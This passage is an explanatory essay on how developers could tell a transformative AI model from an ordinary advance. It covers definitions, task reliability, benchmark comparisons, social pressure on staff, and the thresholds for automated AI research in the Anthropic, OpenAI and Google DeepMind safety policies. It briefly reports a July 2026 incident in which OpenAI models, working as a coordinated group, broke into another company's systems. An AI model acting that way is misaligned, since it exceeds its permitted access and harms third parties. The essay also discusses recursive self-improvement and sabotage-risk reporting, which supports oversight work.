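# How AI developers could recognise a transformative system, and how to measure the difference from an ordinary advance

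## What counts as transformative, and the two ways to be wrong

When a company finishes training a new AI model, its staff compare it with the previous one, and the new model usually does better. Someone then has to judge whether it is an ordinary advance or a transformative system. Most new models are ordinary advances, with abilities and effects about what one would expect from the existing trend. Some researchers expect that one model, or a short run of them, will be transformative and change society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The judgement affects how long the developer keeps testing, who gets access and whom the developer warns. It has to be made early, when there is little evidence besides test results.

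A model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program that uses them gives useful answers. During training, the developer saves copies of these numbers, called checkpoints. The public may end up using a different checkpoint from the one the testers saw. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different models. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A system card is a document, usually published at release, in which the developer reports which tests it ran on the model, what it found and what safeguards it added.

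A change of harness can be mistaken for a change of model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, under the harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare all companies' models. It scored 99.9% under another harness, which let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both runs.

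### Transformative AI and AGI

The standard definition of transformative AI goes by effect. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

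- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing whatever technology goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could perform the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of the transition.

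The condition about jobs concerns what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, so the detailed definition is partly about ability rather than effect. Karnofsky admitted that the definition was still far from precise.

The scale is easy to underrate. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky was writing for, later complained that most readers misunderstood the definition, partly because people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. Open Philanthropy's charts of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history show a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

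Others apply the word to smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) defines three levels. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such a change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI could change most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI could shift the measures of human progress themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's term corresponds to the radical level, so an AI that changed the economy as much as electricity did would be transformative on the paper's scale but not on his.

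They also find no clear case of a single technology producing a radical change alone; clusters of technologies seem to have done it together. One model is therefore unlikely to start a revolution by itself, and it is more useful for a developer to ask whether the model belongs to a cluster that could.

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system is able to do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, with autonomy as a further axis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differing definitions.

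AI can be transformative without being AGI, and the reverse is also possible. Karnofsky imagined AI that speeds up science enormously by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, yet lacks many human abilities. He later named such a system PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". As AISafety.info summarises it, his thesis was that automated research would be enough for explosive effects without AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already qualify as AGI. If they are right, AGI arrived without a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to Johnson, who described their work for the University of California, they regard profitability as a possible product of general intelligence, not part of its definition.

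Many serious people think they are wrong. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised the model but declined to call it AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet to learn. These people disagree about which abilities should count, so another benchmark result would not settle the argument.

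### What a developer can observe sooner

Developers can't apply a definition based on effects on the day training ends, because the effects haven't happened yet. For this reason, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" in the definitions of all their levels. Open Philanthropy notes that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. The growth figures of the time would not have looked revolutionary either. Annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was extraordinary because that growth continued for decades. Developers therefore rely on things they can observe sooner, mainly broad ability, autonomy on long tasks and acceleration of AI research.

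Broad ability is the easiest of these to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for example, proposes to measure AI systems against human cognitive abilities. But even a careful framework can lack a usable test. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), "Levels of AGI" set out requirements for future benchmarks but did not supply a set of tests that anyone could run. Breadth is also the wrong thing to look for in a system that is dangerous in only one area. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that an AI could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. It recommends watching for particular abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

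Autonomy on long tasks comes closer to real work. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" framework grades a system by how long its tasks would take a person. A "1-second AGI" can recognise the objects in a picture, and a "1-month AGI" can develop a new app. Length matters because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets 99% of steps right, with independent errors, will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), so a small gain in reliability can let it complete much longer tasks. But task length doesn't measure what a task is worth or whether people will let the system do it. For example, a medical researcher's job can include experiments on people, and if society does not allow an AI to run those, the AI cannot do the job, however able it is.

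Faster AI research is itself an effect, but only on the developer's own work. It could show up within months, while effects on the wider economy may take decades. But it is the hardest stand-in to establish, because the developer has to use the model for a while before there is anything to measure, and research may have sped up for other reasons, such as the company buying more computing power or hiring more people. A model could also transform biology or warfare while doing very little for AI research.

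### Whether there is any such moment

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that looking for a decisive moment is a mistake. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, they say, because the atomic explosion was unmistakable and its consequences followed quickly. They argue that AGI has neither feature, and that each way of defining it fails. A definition by impact describes the state of the world, so lab tests cannot show whether a system meets it. A definition by internals, such as whether the system really understands or reasons as people do, has proved very hard to turn into a measurement. A definition by behaviour relies on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making anything useful.

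They argue that a model's impact depends on diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through the economy. Companies have to build products around the model, train workers to use them and reorganise, and laws and norms have to adjust. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. They also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people set it up and permit it to do. On this view, people can tell whether a model was transformative only in hindsight, not on the day of its release, and a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and policymakers no reason to do anything differently.

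As an argument about the word AGI this is hard to fault, and the Astra launch supports it. It is weaker as an argument about the pace of AI research, where diffusion hardly matters. A developer whose new model speeds up research can use it at once, on its own computers and with its own staff, without having to win over outside customers. The faster research then produces better models, which speed up research further. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this loop can speed things up without limit. But they allow that they could be wrong and that the result might include "some discontinuities in impact", and they call for early-warning systems. This is in tension with their subtitle, which denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

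The reply has limits. A loop inside AI companies does not put AI into hospitals or factories, so the diffusion argument still applies to most of the economy, at least until the loop produces systems that can speed up adoption. The loop also has bottlenecks. Kapoor and Narayanan mention computing costs, slow collection of real-world data and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. *At a glance*, an index of their essays, lists one from August 2026 in which they argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The evidence is early and comes from two case studies.

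*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical condition. The key quantity is the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. Growth can run towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each generation of models is twice as capable as the last:

- If every generation takes six months, capability doubles every six months, which is fast but plainly exponential.
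- If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the times add up as 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on. The total never exceeds twelve months, and on paper capability passes every limit within a year.

Growth can also fall between these cases. If each generation takes six months but brings a larger multiple than the last, growth outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite. Large training runs need weeks or months of computing, so faster researchers alone would not reduce the time per generation to zero. The feedback loop is therefore a good reason for a developer to measure research acceleration first, but it does not show that any acceleration found will lead to runaway growth.

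### Misses and false alarms

A developer can miss a transformative system by judging it to be an ordinary advance, or raise a false alarm by judging an ordinary advance to be transformative.

If developers fail to recognise a transformative system, they release it with the testing, security and access rules that suited its predecessor. Governments and the public learn about it late, probably from its effects. If the system speeds up AI research, the mistake also becomes more harmful over time, because the next model arrives sooner than anyone has planned for and the safeguards are further behind.

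The harm from a false alarm is easier to see. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safeguards after an incident in July 2026 in which its models had broken into another company's systems. It also judged that Astra met the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy (a capability threshold is a level of ability or effect that triggers stronger precautions). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave only certain partners access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The judgement concerned only cybersecurity and may well have been correct. Had it been wrong, OpenAI and its customers would have put up with the delay and restrictions for no benefit, and the next warning would have been harder to believe.

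A developer can reasonably take precautions even when it thinks a model is unlikely to be transformative. Let *p* be the probability that the model is transformative, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Treating the model as ordinary has an expected loss of *pM*, and treating it as transformative has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, so precaution is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%; if it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. Nobody has a good estimate of *M*, however, and a 1% threshold might trigger warnings at every major release until people ignored them.

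The company that makes this calculation has a stake in the result. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the enormous incentives to declare AGI, since doing so can support a company's valuation and attract talent. But crossing a written safety threshold brings delay and restrictions, so the same company has reason to play down having crossed one.

Even a disinterested judge would have trouble estimating *p*, because the estimate depends so much on which results the judge looks at. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Kamradt calling Astra "a meaningful step change" based on its ARC puzzle results. But it also reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and that OpenAI's previous model got the same score.

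## Why a breakthrough can look like the next version

A transformative model could produce results as mixed as Astra's, so careful people can fail to recognise it. This can happen because of how developers test and compare models, or because of the position of the people who would have to speak up.

### Small gains in reliability

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *p* to the power of *n*, so the model has even odds of finishing a task when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

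| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete. But if accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, a test of single steps shows a gain of only half a percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, that is the difference between ten mistakes and five, which could easily be due to luck. A saturated test, where the best models already score near the maximum, has little room to show any gain.

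Real mistakes are not independent, and the departures push in different directions:

- A model may notice its own mistakes and repair them. If it catches half of them before they do harm, it can do tasks twice as long, though a test of single steps may show no improvement.
- Mistakes may cluster in certain tasks. Take a model that averages 99% because it is perfect on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the rest. It will finish about 51% of 200-step tasks, where the formula predicts 13%. Halving its error rate then raises the figure only to 57%, a much smaller jump than the formula's, from 13% to 37%.
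- A wrong assumption early on can spoil everything after it, so the error rate may climb as the task gets longer.
- Some tasks contain one step that the model can't do at all, and no amount of reliability elsewhere will help.

The formula is a poor way to predict what a model will do, but it explains how a large change can look like a small one. Developers can look for a model that barely improves on short tasks but finishes many more long ones.

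Whether a breakthrough looks like the next version depends partly on the measure used. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score per model. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A reader's comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model raises its ECI by making progress on benchmarks on which other models do poorly, and its time horizon by succeeding more consistently at longer coding tasks.

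Users may also adopt a tool suddenly once it becomes reliable enough. In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gives the example of digital cameras, which remained a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's, then took over the market within a couple of years. Early in 2024 he asked GPT-4 to do work like redrawing a graph from an old PDF, and the results were nonsense. A few months later two newer models did it almost flawlessly, and he decided to hand such work over from then on. One person's prompts are weak evidence about the models, but the mechanism is plausible. A tool saves little effort if you have to redo half the work, and a modest fall in errors can make it worth using every day.

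Mollick recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks AI can almost do and trying them again on every new model. A developer could do the same with long tasks from its own work.

### Comparison with the last model

Developers usually compare a new model with the one it replaces, which is usually recent. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the seventeen models that took the lead between then and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent jumps between leaders as faster but smaller.

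Epoch's scores show how a run of small steps adds up. These are the successive leaders from August 2025 to April 2026:

| New leader | Released | ECI | Gain on previous leader | Gain on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.43 | 2.95 | 3.43 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.72 | 1.29 | 4.72 |
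| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 | 5.85 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.91 | 2.06 | 7.91 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.29 | 3.38 | 11.29 |

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Each has a confidence interval 9 to 12 points wide, and the intervals of neighbouring leaders overlap heavily, so anyone comparing each model only with the previous one could have dismissed every step as noise. But the intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro do not overlap.

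A change of pace is even harder to see by comparing one version with the next. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Over seven weeks, those rates produce gains of 1.1 and 2.0 points, so a typical new leader would have gained only about one extra point even though progress had nearly doubled in speed. If a company also releases models twice as often when its progress doubles, the step from one version to the next doesn't grow at all. The table of models in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* runs to December 2025, so that analysis came at least twenty months after the change.

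Epoch's count of leaders has limits. It treats any increase, however small, as a change at the top, and it uses today's estimates of past scores. It also mixes companies, whereas a developer mostly compares a model with its own previous one. The time between one developer's models can also be short. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between February and June 2026. Opus 4.7 scored less than a point above Opus 4.6, and Fable 5 scored more than five points above it.

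A developer can easily see the total change across versions, as well as the latest step, by comparing each new model with a fixed older one, such as the best model from a year earlier.

### Uses that people find after release

Training fixes the numbers that make up a model, but people keep finding better ways to use the model. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting. Early users of language models mostly asked a question and expected an immediate answer. In January 2022, a Google team led by Jason Wei published a method that puts a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before the question. The model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share that PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, solved from about 18% to 57% without further training.

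A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic without the examples. When they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from about 18% to 79% on another set of arithmetic problems.

Developers had understandably overlooked this method, which helped only very large models. Small ones often wrote fluent nonsense and did no better, so a cheap trial on a small model would have suggested that the idea was worthless. Kojima's team used a later version of GPT-3 with extra training, so their result does not show that the original 2020 model already had the same ability. But it does show that a score can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. If a score rises a lot when only the prompt changes, the earlier score came from weak elicitation, and further gains may still be possible.

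ChatGPT differs because the surprise was mostly in how people responded to it. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback, and it had a million users within five days. OpenAI described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model, and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. It was built on a model from a series that had finished training early that year.

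The recollections of OpenAI's staff mostly support the common claim that they did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. John Schulman, one of the company's founders, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that he had expected it to gain a following, but not to reach this level of mainstream popularity. Jan Leike, who also worked on it, pointed out that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year. Liam Fedus was also surprised, but he said a private trial had given the team some confidence that people would enjoy it. So they expected people to like it but badly underestimated how many would. These are memories from three months after the launch, and a forecast written before it would be better evidence.

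ChatGPT was an ordinary advance by the usual comparison, and that was about right as a judgement of the model's abilities, but it made those abilities easier for people to use. Mollick noticed the same thing on a smaller scale in 2024. OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs programs inside a chat, had been available for over a year and could do more than the similar "artifacts" feature of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But artifacts were faster and easier to use, and he found that this made the difference. No test before release would have detected that, because it only shows up in what people do with the product. A developer that judges a system on release day should therefore reassess it after some months of use.

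### What many copies can do together

Testers often score a model on one run at a time. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and their combined results may be quite different from what the score of a single run would suggest.

Running a model repeatedly can make it much more likely to solve a problem. If one run solves a problem 2% of the time, a hundred independent runs will solve it at least once about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This is useful only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as testing a program or checking a proof with software. The runs also have to differ. All the copies have the same weights, so they may share the same blind spots. If the model always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, a hundred runs will still solve only 2%.

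Copies can also divide the work and share what they find. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 worked as a large group and exchanged messages.

Scale may also explain part of a recent change in software security. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had said that this model could find such flaws by itself, and Anthropic's partners were already using it to do so. The total does not separate how well each copy of the model searched from how many copies were searching, but people have to repair the flaws in either case.

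Running a hundred copies also takes a hundred times the computing power, and the copies can duplicate each other's work or spread each other's mistakes. To find out how much extra copies help, a developer can run the same task with one copy, ten and a hundred. If success levels off quickly, the score of a single run was a fair guide to what the model can do, but if success keeps climbing, that score missed most of it.

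### Why staff may not say so

Even if the tests show something unusual, someone at the company has to report it, and the company has motives both to exaggerate the result and to play it down. It can describe the same model as historic to investors and as incremental in a safety report. When a launch announcement and a system card describe a model very differently, outsiders have good reason to ask which description the staff believe.

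Social pressure also affects individuals, regardless of what their company wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known argument about this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which answered people who proposed leaving safety work until AGI was closer. Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that she strongly agreed with about half of the essay.

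Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone keeps a calm face and takes the other calm faces as a sign that all is well.

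Grace tentatively accepts this but doubts that fear explains much of it. People find it just as hard to wear a cape in public or to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, so the pressure may be against standing out in any way. She also questions whether the groups were wrong. There was no fire, and someone who sees two other people unworried has some reason to worry less.

Yudkowsky next argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people walk out when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Grace thinks this is mostly false. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people who had company stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Where alarms do work, she gives more ordinary explanations: they wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, or an authority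 such as a university has decided in advance that everybody must leave.

Yudkowsky then argues that no event short of AGI itself will play the part of an alarm, because every sign will stay open to argument. He gives several reasons:

- People very close to a breakthrough have misjudged it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.
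- Researchers judge the distance by how hard their work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts to do easy things.
- Every success has a deflating explanation. The impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be those that were easier than anyone had thought. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without general methods.
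- Confident forecasts often have no worked-out model behind them. At a conference where most of the panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive feat that they were very sure nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, only two of them offered an answer, and both sounded tentative.

He also cites a survey of 352 researchers who estimated that the automation of all occupations was either 121 or 44 years away, depending on how the question was asked. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as readers pointed out in comments on the essay, the researchers who gave the later date had first been asked when a series of particular jobs would be automated, which may have made their final estimate later.

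Grace objects that people have rarely needed a clear sign in order to act, though she does not claim that one is coming. When there may be a fire, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another gets up to look, and whoever leaves first makes leaving easier for the rest. She thinks concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering grew in roughly this way, from a few worried scientists to wide action, without a single moment when everyone agreed.

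Yudkowsky and Grace therefore give different advice. Yudkowsky concludes that people should act while still unsure, because anyone who waits for certainty will be too late to help. Grace wants people to keep reading the evidence, correct for the pressure to seem calm, and build the alarm they lack, just as people built fire alarms. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks "before social incentives hit" and getting people in authority to agree on what to do if a system meets them. She also suggests that a company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the power to make a team set a project aside.

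Yudkowsky has been right that people would keep arguing about the signs of AGI. He wrote that one sign researchers were waiting for was an AI that seems smart in conversation, and that such an AI would be AGI. A reader later asked in a comment on the essay whether ChatGPT therefore counted, since it seemed pretty smart in conversation. People still disagree about whether far stronger models count. Yudkowsky's point about outsiders applies less well to a leading developer, whose staff know more about their own model than anyone else does. But the work always feels hard to them, and they can explain away a surprising result as well as anyone.

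Grace better explains how people come to act, and a company can take precautions without the whole world agreeing. But the process she describes may be too slow. She admits that the usual exchange of evidence and worry "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and when the lead changes every seven weeks, colleagues may still be discussing possible warning signs from one model when the next arrives.

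Yudkowsky and Grace both offer ways to find out whether staff are holding back. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that everyone shared your estimate and agreed on what to do about it. If your hesitation disappears, it was never about the evidence. His question to the panel would also work inside a company if staff wrote down their answers before training began. If the model then did something on their list, it would be hard to dismiss. Grace suggests talking in pairs or small groups first, because people find it easier to admit a worry to one colleague than to a full room.

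Raising an alarm too early can also damage a person's credibility. *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* was a 2022 appeal to leaders of the effective altruism movement. Its author soon withdrew it as rash and apologised. The author stood by the estimates of how likely roughly human-level AGI was, but told readers to adjust their view of the author's future opinions. An engineer who calls a model transformative takes the same personal risk. If the company has agreed beforehand which result will trigger a warning, the engineer only has to report the result.

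## Writing the threshold down before the model exists

An engineer can report that a model has met an agreed condition only if the company wrote the condition down before it saw the results. Every vague word in a threshold has several defensible readings. Once the scores are in, the people choosing between those readings know which one would delay the launch, so even honest people can end up changing the threshold.

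OpenAI's wording caused this kind of trouble in July 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems. Experts disagreed about whether the models had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The wording allowed both views, and by then everyone knew the consequences of each. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted one expert who thought the threshold might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

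Setting the criterion early also prevents some false alarms, because a company that wants to announce a breakthrough can't pick the one measure afterwards on which its model looks transformative.

### What three companies have written

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI that does AI research. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

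| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | For how long | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Its human researchers | Not stated | A set of planned precautions, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automated research | The expected pace and the fastest past pace, both without significant help from AI | Not stated for the doubling; at least three model generations for the past pace | The same |
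| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time | The pace of 2024 | Several months, for the faster pace | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
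| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates | Not stated | Security measures and a reasoned safety case, also for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Human teams | Not stated | The same |

These thresholds differ widely. A company progressing three times as fast as before would be past Anthropic's acceleration threshold but well short of OpenAI's critical one. Some thresholds concern what a model could do and others how much research has already sped up, so a developer might cross one kind months before the other.

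Anthropic defines "double" most carefully, as making as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. Suppose the baseline is that each year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", so doubling the pace means a factor of 81 in a year (9 × 9), not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, since twice the input doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

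OpenAI's critical level is vaguer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. That article and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* point out that OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards a critical model would need. A halt "until we have specified safeguards" could therefore last a week or several years.

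Anthropic plans to have certain precautions ready by the time a model crosses its threshold, including ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

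### How Anthropic's line changed

The first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic has since added one and rewritten it several times:

- In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, and asked staff for a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Its reasons were that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.
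- In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower line was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling.
- In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. The acceleration line now referred to squeezing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.
- In April 2026 it explained that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall and not the productivity of researchers. Readers had pointed out that the wording could mean either.
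- In July 2026 it settled a harder question, which was whether AI could cross the line without the overall pace rising at all.

To illustrate the July question, suppose a company's models usually gain 10 points a year on some index. This year, a shortage of computing power would have cut the gain to 5, but with AI help the company still gains 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, yet the trend looks unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue if the shortage kept cancelling out the help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

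Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, has the more detailed definitions. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording on AI research harder to parse but fine.

One can read this history as a company learning to measure something difficult. The April ambiguity was real, and fixing it made the threshold easier to check. Outsiders were also asking for more care. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, partly because it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic also logs each change with its reasons, so anyone can check what it did.

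The other reading is that the threshold moves when models get close to it, and the timing gives this some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewrite. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research, though it notes that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The baseline also became more demanding, because a company now has to double the *fastest* extended pace it achieved without much help from AI, which is harder than doubling an average.

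Mowshowitz expects that, in general, when a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, Anthropic and its rivals will change the line or find a way around it. He also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed the line even when it hasn't. There is some evidence for the second prediction. Anthropic published the kind of report on sabotage risks that crossing the threshold would have called for, while it still maintained that Opus 4.6 was below it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies may sometimes loosen a rule, but he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a model is about to test the rule.

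Better measurement is the more convincing explanation for the April change. The July change is harder to judge. Anthropic's reason is coherent, and a rise in the actual pace is easier to observe than a gap between the actual pace and an imagined one. But the change excludes a company that already owes half its progress to AI. If that company's shortage of computing power ended, its pace could double within months even if its models gained no new abilities. The wording also has practical consequences, because Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought in November 2026 that Anthropic's acceleration threshold had already been crossed.

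A developer can make such changes easier to trust by applying the old and new wordings to the same data and publishing both results. If the results match, the revision has done no harm. If the model falls below the threshold only under the new wording, the developer should keep the old wording until the next model.

### From a phrase to a test

Suppose a company's policy applies to any model that "dramatically accelerates AI research". Before staff can test for this, they have to make six choices:

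1. They need a metric. A frozen version of a capability index would do, with a fixed set of benchmarks and a rule on whether unreleased models count. Lines of code or staff surveys would measure something else.
2. They need a baseline with calendar dates, and they should calculate its rate now. "Historical rates" lets someone choose the dates later.
3. The faster pace has to last. One strong model can produce a spectacular quarter, so the rule might require twelve months and at least four models.
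4. AI has to be responsible for some stated share of the increase. If progress rose from 10 points a year to 22, a rule that asks for half would require AI to account for at least 6 of the extra 12. Anthropic's wording asks only whether it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. That is a fairly low bar, but two reasonable people could place it differently.
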